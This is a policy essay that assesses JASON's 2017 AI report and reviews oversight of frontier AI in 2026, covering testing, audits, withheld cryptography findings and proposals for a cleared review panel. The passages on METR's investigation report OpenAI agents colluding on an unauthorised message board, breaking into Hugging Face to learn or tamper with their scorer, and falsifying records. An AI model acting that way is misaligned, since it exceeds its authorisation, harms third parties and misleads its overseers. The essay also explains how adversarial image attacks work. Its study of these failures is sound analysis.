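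JASON might not have learned much more about the frontier of the field from secret briefings. It found that only large organisations with huge data sets and many graphics chips could do the most advanced research. Several of these were companies, and a government clearance does not give access to company secrets. The Jasons had noticed where the frontier was moving, but they heard from only one person who worked there. Nobody came from DeepMind, the Google group whose game-playing programs they discussed at some length.

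### The case against alarm

The Jasons were sceptical about AGI because machines had repeatedly done things that people had thought would need general intelligence, using methods that turned out to be narrow. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with modest chess knowledge and a vast amount of fast searching. That year a New York Times article predicted that a computer beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won such a match in 2016 by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves, and JASON saw no breakthrough in general thinking in that either.

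The panel called recent progress in deep learning revolutionary. By its figures, computers' error rate at labelling images fell from 25% in 2011 to about 3% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. But the panel expected this progress to affect AGI "only modestly".

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2016, but the remark about existential threats had much weaker support. JASON cited a newspaper article about Hawking and Musk, a Wikipedia entry on AGI, and a report by the AI100 Study Panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, but no survey of computer scientists. The AI100 report, which looked ahead only to 2030, found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". This suggests that JASON's view was mainstream. But concern about a distant threat is not necessarily uninformed, and JASON gave no argument for treating it as such.

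Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned publicly about losing control of advanced AI, also briefed the Jasons, on "Prospects for General Intelligence". They praised his software, which distinguishes nuclear tests from earthquakes. Yet when they dismissed existential threats, they quoted Hawking and Musk but not Russell.

Press accounts made JASON's verdict sound firmer than it was. Motherboard's headline was *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, a much stronger claim than JASON's. The Federation of American Scientists added that sentient machines might always be fiction. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to work on existential threats, told Motherboard he agreed they were unlikely in the near term, though he wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. Another interviewee, the technical analyst Andrew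 Owen Martin, thought AGI was impossible, a more extreme position than JASON's.

### Why deep learning was hard to trust

A deep neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a non-linear function. Engineers train the network on many examples, making small changes to the weights to reduce its errors.

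JASON worried about what it called the "ilities", including reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability". With effort, engineers can write and check the program that runs a network much as they would any other software. The weights are harder to check, because a large network has millions or billions of them and nobody chose their values, which depend on the training examples, their order and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job will probably give different answers in rare cases. JASON called a network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable", because nobody can work out from the weights exactly how the network reaches its answers.

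Testing can't fill the gap, because there are far too many possible inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, which makes it a point in a space of three million dimensions. Most points in that space look like random noise. Pictures of animals occupy tiny, intertwined regions, and the network has to draw boundaries between them.

JASON illustrated the danger with a published experiment in which a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The experimenters calculated which small changes would move the image most directly towards being classified as a gibbon, and added them at a strength of 0.007. The new picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

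Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose an image has *n* numbers, and changing one of them by a small amount *ε* raises the network's score for "gibbon" by *ε* × *g* on average, if an attacker picks the right direction each time. Changing all of them raises the score by about

*n* × *ε* × *g*.

For three million numbers and a change of 0.007, the total is 21,000 × *g*, although no single pixel looks different.

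JASON expected that such a space would always contain pockets where the network is wrong. Some commercial products could tolerate these errors, but weapons probably could not. JASON recommended that the Pentagon help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline. The computer scientist Mary Shaw had described fields as growing from a craft, through a commercial stage, into professional engineering, and JASON put AI early in the commercial stage. It suggested using neural networks as parts of larger systems, supervised by more conventional software. It also wanted testers to look for failures outside the range of expected behaviour, because checking a list of requirements would miss them.

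Nobody can predict a human pilot's response to every situation either, and air forces manage this risk with training, supervision and records of past performance. This objection to JASON's argument has some force, because JASON showed that failures are impossible to rule out, which reveals little about how often they occur. But people have long experience of how pilots fail, and JASON's point was that they had very little intuition about how neural networks fail. The panda image that a network misclassified as a gibbon supports that point.

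### How the two judgements look in December 2026

General-purpose AI models, which are deep neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved major open theorems. JASON expected this technology to affect AGI only modestly, but it has produced much of the breadth that JASON used to define AGI.

The other part of the definition, that the machine has long-term goals of its own, is less settled. JASON complained that people used "autonomy" both for the freedom to set one's own goals and for the ability to follow complicated rules automatically. It wrote that existing weapons were "not even a small step" towards the first kind. Today's AI agents don't fit either meaning well. People give them tasks, but the agents choose how to carry them out, and in 2026 some broke into an outside company's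 systems without authorisation.

JASON's warning about the "ilities" has held up much better. In 2023 staff of the NNSA and its laboratories were planning to use AI in nuclear weapons work. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) described trustworthy AI as a rapidly evolving subject. It said that until researchers settled the open problems, high-consequence decisions would require either validated uses of AI or a person in the loop. In 2026 a United Nations panel warned that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*.

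The panda argument explains why testers can't rule out bad behaviour, but not why an agent would work around a restriction. A more likely explanation for that is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to raise a score. The program may learn any trick that raises the score, including ones its designers would have forbidden. JASON described the method and DeepMind's use of it to beat human players at about half of 43 Atari video games, but did not mention this risk.

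The Jasons treated unreliability as a weakness of deep learning, and loss of control as a worry about AGI, which they saw as a small, separate field. Separating the two problems was their most important mistake, because both now arise in the same systems.

Opinion has also changed among the kind of people JASON advises. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans lose control* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey about AI in which nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. The survey does not measure the danger, and worried officials may have been more likely to reply, but "at best uninformed" probably does not describe them well. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes the Academies' work on AI's risks, including work on biotechnology and cybersecurity.

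### Why JASON missed the change

The panel noted several clues to how AI would develop. It described a street scene in which a man plays the accordion, and said that no machine could yet discuss whether a passer-by would put money in his tip bag. It then wrote that deep learning might do so with enough data on human behaviour, and that no "clear, bright line" separated existing abilities from those that seemed to need general intelligence. It also explained how to train a network to predict each next word in a sentence, and noted that such a network could help to answer questions. Developers later trained general-purpose language models in much the same way.

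The Jasons also found that larger networks did better with more data, and that computing power limited network size. Researchers sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips. Doubling both the network and the data would take four times as much computing, while each new generation of chip technology gave only about 20% more operations for the same energy. At that rate, a fourfold gain would take nearly eight generations. JASON looked to better chip designs and leaner networks for most of the improvement. Companies made those improvements, but they also bought far more chips.

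Nobody should expect a panel in 2016 to have put all this together, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until June 2017. JASON was also right that neural networks would become parts of larger systems, since AI agents now use search engines and other software. It was too hopeful about some alternatives, such as statistical models that need much less data because people build knowledge into them. It contradicted itself on self-driving cars, blaming policy more than technology for their slow arrival in one chapter but describing their performance in another as only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions.

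More AI specialists might not have prevented the miss, because the AI100 panel was made up of specialists and had reached a similar conclusion. JASON has its roots in physics, and the report lists no authors, so an outsider can't tell how many of them had worked on AI. But they clearly understood the technology, and an appendix derives the standard training algorithm step by step.

The choice of briefers also explains a little of JASON's view of AGI. Two of the academics presented approaches to human-level AI from outside deep learning, and JASON classed AGI as a small part of research on representing knowledge, which made a revolution in neural networks seem largely irrelevant to it. A larger group of briefers from the leading companies might have challenged this view. But one briefing was titled "Deep Learning and General Intelligence", and Russell gave another, so the panel did hear from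 people who connected deep learning with AGI or took the risks seriously.

The questions JASON was given best explain most of what its study missed. All four items concerned the state of knowledge in 2016, and JASON's answers were largely correct for that year. The wider assignment also covered how recent advances might relate to future AGI, but nobody asked what would happen if AGI arrived sooner than expected, what early signs to watch for, or how a capable system might escape control. Those questions would have given the panel a reason to connect its findings on scale, reinforcement learning and unreliability. It might still have got the timing wrong, as most experts did.

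The question JASON was given does not justify the phrase "at best uninformed", because the sponsor had not asked for a poll of computer scientists. The Jasons had worked through the physics themselves when they studied the hafnium bomb and fallout barriers in Vietnam, but in the 2017 study they adopted the prevailing opinion of another field without testing the argument against that opinion.

The mistake could have mattered because, as Aftergood told Motherboard, Pentagon officials use JASON's reports as a "reality check". The Pentagon told Motherboard that it carefully considered every report when deciding what research to fund, but gave no example of any change it had made because of this one. JASON's first recommendation urged the Pentagon to keep a group of knowledgeable staff to follow the fastest-moving areas of AI. Such a group would have had a good chance of noticing when JASON's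 forecast began to fail.

### Health care in 2017, nuclear weapons in 2023

JASON returned to AI within a year, for the Department of Health and Human Services. Two department agencies, one for health information technology and one for research on health care quality, ran the project with support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, according to Health Information & the Law's *New JASON report* (2018). In *Hype to Reality*, the sponsor explained that it had asked about AI's abilities, limits and uses over the next ten years. This gave the panel an explicit reason to look ahead, which the Pentagon's four questions had not done.

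The Jasons finished the health study in December 2017. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* (2018), they found that AI was beginning to play a growing part in changing medicine, and that programs for detecting skin cancer performed about as well as dermatologists. They imagined patients using phones to track signs of cancer or heart disease every week. The abstract, which OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* reproduces, compares AI with the best doctors only on "well-defined diagnostic tasks".

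They also saw obstacles, including a shortage of training data and the risk of misinformation, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. JASON recommended building systems to combine data from smart devices, studying how to encourage people to share health data, and adopting open policies so that others could reproduce the results of large computer models. The last recommendation applies to patients a concern that resembles JASON's worry about the "ilities" in weapons.

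These two studies are the only ones on AI in FAS's archive of unclassified reports, whose newest entries date from January 2022. JASON later did more work on AI. Ahrens and colleagues thank the members of a "2023 JASON AI Letter Study" for reviewing and commenting on the NNSA's strategy, which came out in March 2024. They do not describe the letter study's findings or say which comments they accepted.

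The strategy shows why the NNSA might want reviewers with clearances. It proposes extending large AI models with classified data on nuclear weapons so that they could help trace the causes of defects in warheads. Scientists without clearances could assess the general method, but only people with access to the weapons data could check whether the models' answers were right.

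## Who reviews secret evidence about AI hazards now

A few companies hold most of the secret evidence about AI hazards. A government clearance doesn't give access to their unreleased models, test results or records of what their AI agents have done, because these are company secrets. In 2026 OpenAI let outside researchers read part of such a record after its agents broke into another company. The US government has been testing the strongest models before release, under rules it refuses to publish. When OpenAI and its rival Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, they told the government and withheld the details from the public.

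### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, many of the agents OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders study transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

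*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and spoke to OpenAI staff. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent deliberately falsified part of the record. The falsifications that the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

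The review also changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had at first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that some agents did want solutions, but most often they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. A company can deal with theft by guarding the answers better, but agents that try to manipulate whatever is grading them are a more general problem. Nobody could have identified that motive without reading the transcripts.

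OpenAI agreed to an investigation of only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has since disclosed.

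OpenAI also wrote its own report, which drew partly on the outsiders' work. The outsiders did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so their visit is not an endorsement of it.

METR could publish its findings, subject to redactions by OpenAI. It told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. JASON's readers don't have this modest protection. When the NNSA blacked out the summary of the 2026 plutonium study, the Jasons could not tell anyone whether the hidden text mattered.

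METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy. That removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs a company's permission to see anything, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next request. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to run or at least review those investigations, and to examine how an agent's motives arose from its training. METR's agreement with OpenAI allowed it to study what the agents were trying to do, but did not cover how those aims arose in training.

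### The October dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

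The dispute was partly about contact with METR. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can invite an evaluator and still limit what its staff may pass on, and an employee whose job is to inform the evaluator may reasonably see some of those limits as an obstacle to safety. An outsider who has not read the messages and the policies can't tell whether the researchers disclosed something METR should not have seen or OpenAI punished them for being helpful.

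OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, including customers' data and unfixed security flaws. If employees could hand an evaluator anything they liked, companies would probably invite fewer evaluators. But evaluators need talkative insiders even more than JASON does, because long-serving Jasons know what to ask for, while someone who spends six days in a company depends on the staff to tell them. Employees who believe they could be fired for a frank answer will be more guarded, even if OpenAI's account of these dismissals is entirely correct.

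### Government tests before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the national security law publication Lawfare, concluded that the system amounts to licensing in practice.

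VandeHei (2026) similarly reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he does not name them. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and does not know why officials keep it quiet.

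The companies see at least the consequences of these tests, but the public does not even know the rules. In early November, the technology news outlet The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Questions that test whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon would reveal which facts a weapon-maker needs, and the correct answers may be classified. A test of hacking ability may rely on software flaws that nobody has fixed. But none of this requires the government to hide who conducts the tests, how long they take, what happens when a model fails, or whether the company can appeal.

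VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities. That is plausible for code-breaking and hacking but less convincing for nuclear weapons, because the NNSA and its laboratories hold the design data testers would need to judge a model's answers.

JASON lets outside scientists examine an agency's secret work. In pre-release testing, the agency examines a company's work, and no outside group is known to check the agency. A company will notice if officials hold back a harmless model and can complain, although a firm whose products the government has already withdrawn once may prefer to keep quiet. But if a badly designed test leads officials to pass a dangerous model, the company has little reason to object and nobody else will know.

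Testing shortly before release also misses dangers that arise inside the company. Greenblatt attributes most of the July attack to an internal OpenAI model, and only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents did the damage during an evaluation, without any public release. A government tester who receives a finished product 30 days before launch would not have helped.

### Auditors and inspectors

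The White House has also asked companies to arrange their own reviews. In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

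The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of the year, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

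Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for the audit. JASON's sponsors also pay for their reviews and still receive unfavourable findings, but Jasons have other jobs and the group usually has several sponsors. A firm that specialises in auditing advanced AI would have about six obvious clients, and losing one could seriously hurt its business.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. It had not become law by 4 December. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would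 begin around July 2028.

Resident evaluators would not need an invitation, and they could examine a model throughout training instead of only at the end. They might have noticed the message boards in May. But they would still be government employees or agents reporting to the government, so the draft would improve officials' access to evidence more than anyone else's unless it also gave outside scientists or the public a right to the results.

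### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve without a secret key. A much faster way to solve one of them could let an attacker read private messages or forge digital signatures.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about discoveries of this kind (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

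The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates they found the weaknesses. The statement does not name the affected systems or estimate how much computing power an attack would need. VandeHei's account is a little more alarming. He writes that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts can be true, because an attack that needs an enormous computer does not immediately threaten ordinary users.

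The government warned the public before the companies explained themselves. On 2 December the NSA called on organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is built to resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies supported the call. On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, fell sharply.

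Withholding the evidence caused that confusion, but there is a strong case for withholding it. Defenders already know to replace the old systems with post-quantum ones, and the details would not change that advice but could save an attacker months of work. Withholding evidence is therefore easier to justify in the cryptography case than in the dispute over plutonium pits, where a warning without the evidence would be of little use.

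As of 7 December, no published account names a scientist outside the companies and the government who has examined the withheld findings. Much of the early discussion was based on guesswork. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces some of it to misreadings of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. Aaronson had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly withholding "one or more bombshells", and that some new algorithms would break systems in use. He turned out to be right that the companies had unpublished discoveries, but he was making a forecast and had not reviewed them.

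The NSA's own mathematicians have presumably checked the work, and few people are better qualified. But the NSA also breaks codes and can gain from a weakness that its targets have not repaired, so it might be tempted to play one down. Its conduct in this case suggests it did not, since VandeHei reports that it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected.

### The results that outsiders did see

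Anthropic handled another set of discoveries differently. On 16 November it showed several independent cryptographers new results on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and underlies several post-quantum standards. The cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to assess and disclose such discoveries. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day. According to the joint statement of 5 December, these results are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses, so CIRG's assessment does not cover those weaknesses.

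The main result was an attack for a future quantum computer. The standards build their lattices from *k* components, each of size *n*. Leaving out some less important factors, the number of steps in the attack grows as

*n*^(*c* × log *n*),

where *c* depends on *k*. This grows far more slowly than an exponential. Suppose that *c* were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would then raise the work from 2^64 steps to 2^81, while an attack that needs 2^*n* steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. A reader who knew only the formula might conclude that the new standards were in serious trouble.

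CIRG found that the other factors in the real attack are so large that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two main standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by increasing *k*, so their stronger versions do not move towards the parameters where the new attack does best. CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards and choose the highest security level they can. But it expected somebody to improve the attack in the near future, and it wanted standards bodies to approve alternatives based on other mathematics.

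This judgement needed people who know how engineers use the mathematics. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof may not have the security implications people attribute to it. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to work out whether the theorem endangers a bank. Independent cryptographers did this for the lattice results within two weeks, and anyone could then check their reasoning against the published papers. The public has to rely on what the companies and the government say about the withheld findings.

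CIRG is also more open than JASON about its membership. It lists 21 members with their affiliations, and they serve in a personal capacity. At least four have ties to a company or an investment firm, which readers can consider when weighing the group's advice.

CIRG's openness caused trouble at first. Its website appeared shortly before Anthropic published the results, with a list of eminent cryptographers and a promise of a statement. Knodel says people took the existence of such a group as a sign of catastrophe. The title of JASON's secret Vietnam report on nuclear weapons had misled people in much the same way. Readers tend to guess when they know that experts are reviewing something but don't know what the experts think.

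The companies seem to follow a reasonable rule of publishing only attacks that don't threaten systems in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The findings the companies are withholding concern cryptography that protects the internet. Only the companies and the government decide which discoveries are safe to publish under this rule, and outsiders cannot check the difficult cases.

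CIRG also asked AI companies to share their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into trying to break them. This information would help engineers choose what to use next, and most of it should be safer to release than a working attack. The joint statement gives one example, that the post-quantum standards are unaffected, but does not describe the effort behind that conclusion.

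### The NSA's request and the case against a pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. By the next day, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the report (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Their joint statement on 5 December did not mention a pause.

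*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) is a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. It says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

The sources told Reuters that the NSA is also considering permanent rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on government secrets, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The proposal would treat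 some of a company's own mathematics much as the Atomic Energy Act treats privately produced data on nuclear weapons.

JASON uses clearances to bring outside scientists into secret work, but the NSA's rule would shut many of them out. One of the Reuters sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. Five of CIRG's members list only institutions outside the United States, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. A review limited to people with US clearances would probably exclude most or all of them.

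Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" because encryption is a huge national security issue. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects such control to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

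The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser takes a position between them in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, since defenders need time to assess it and respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust modern cryptography because it has survived decades of open attack and peer review, and that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

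The companies' experience supports her. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third group could probably do the same, although it is unclear from the joint statement whether they found the same ones. The timing is another reason against a long pause. Reuters' source cited estimates that Chinese AI models are 90 days behind American ones, while OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their cryptography in the first half of 2027. If those estimates are right and also apply to cryptography, foreign researchers could catch up before even these two companies finish, let alone slower organisations.

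VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the American work, a concern Goldwasser does not fully answer. Holding off on developing a method does prevent its theft, so a short pause while companies improve their security is defensible. A lasting pause would mean that American defenders learned about new weaknesses later than they could have, and perhaps later than their adversaries.

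Goldwasser also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and the cryptographic research community. The companies and agencies already work together on the withheld findings, but no independent cryptography researcher has yet publicly reported reading them.

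## How a JASON-type panel for AI would work, and the objections

A JASON-type panel for AI would consist of scientists from outside both the government and the AI companies. They would hold security clearances, read the companies' unpublished evidence and answer technical questions about it. Few people have proposed such a panel, and most published plans for overseeing AI rely instead on auditors, resident inspectors or government laboratories that would test models all year round. Nobody appears to have published a full design, so anyone judging the idea has to assemble it from JASON's record and parts of other plans.

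The government could also ask JASON itself to review AI, since any federal agency can order a study while the umbrella contract is open. But JASON has no right to see company secrets, has no large computers for testing models, and misjudged general AI in 2017.

### Proposals for outside review with clearances

Mingyan Liu made the closest proposal to a JASON-type panel for AI in October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Under the executive order of June 2026, the NSA helps write classified tests of how well AI models can hack. Its director then decides which models are "covered frontier models", and the government asks their developers for early access. Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the tests and judges the results, with no outsider to catch its mistakes.

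Liu wants the Pentagon to hand the testing to federally funded research and development centres. The full memo, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. MITRE is JASON's present host, and the Institute for Defense Analyses was its first. For each model, the Pentagon would issue a task order and the developer would give the centre access. The centre would report in secret that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision.

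Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. The plan would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, though Liu calls the staffing figures hypothetical because the government does not publish the information needed for a firm estimate.

This would make the testers independent of the AI companies, since developers do not fund the centres and the centres' contracts restrict outside work. The testers would be less independent of the government, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work and receive the reports. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". The centres would also test models against benchmarks that the agencies had written. The plan gives no outsider the job of checking whether those benchmarks measure the right things, which a JASON-type panel could do.

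Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) goes much further in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but for a hypothetical situation in which the US government has taken over the development of general AI. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each training run at a new scale and certain uses of the finished model in research. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have. Unlike JASON, which can only advise, the board would have the power, granted by Congress, to refuse approval.

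*Check Before Launch*, from the Washington policy institute Third Way, calls for compulsory vetting of models before release, partly because some agencies hold classified information that could change the verdict on a model's safety. It suggests using either private verification bodies or the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is poorly equipped for the job. Liu doubts that it has the staff to test models within 30 days, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

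### Panels that see only open evidence

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI works from open evidence, so its members need no clearances and other scientists can check their conclusions. The same is true of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK launched with 28 countries and the European Union, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gave only technical feedback on a later update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

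Assessments of this kind are well suited to getting governments to agree on basic facts. But their experts have no right to read the transcripts of the July attack on Hugging Face or the withheld findings on cryptography, so they can add little to what the companies choose to publish about either.

Open panels can also come under political pressure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that scientists draft the UN panel's annual report but that a council of member states be able to amend the wording by a two-thirds majority. The initiative hoped this would win governments' support. A JASON sponsor can suppress a report, but the Jasons still write their own conclusions.

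The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute of about 14 resident scholars with a budget of $12 million a year, slightly more than the government spends on JASON. The scholars would not need access to companies' models, because they would study incentives and institutions, including whether safety frameworks constrain the companies that adopt them. JASON avoids social science, so an institute like this could answer questions that a panel of physicists and computer scientists would handle badly.

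### Choosing the members and the questions

Letting members choose their successors would stop a sponsor from packing the panel, but somebody has to choose the first members. JASON's founders invited their friends, and Palladium calls this the key to the programme because it gave a formal structure to an existing social circle. The people who understand the most capable AI models also form a circle, but many of them work for the companies the panel would examine.

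Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts to the board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help with nominations.

A board of presidential appointees has become a riskier choice. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions have put new limits on the independence of federal agencies. Jasons aren't officials, so no president can dismiss them, although an agency can let their contract lapse. A sensible compromise would be for the National Academy to nominate the first 15 or 20 members and for the members to choose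 all later ones. The panel should publish its members' names and financial interests from the start, which JASON does not do.

Sponsors should not have sole control over the questions. Nobody asked JASON in 2016 what early signs of general AI to watch for. A panel for AI could accept questions from any agency and from congressional committees, and keep some money for studies proposed by its own members. Companies could suggest questions too, but a company that chose the question would avoid subjects that worried it, much as OpenAI limited what METR could investigate in July.

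### Getting both kinds of secrets

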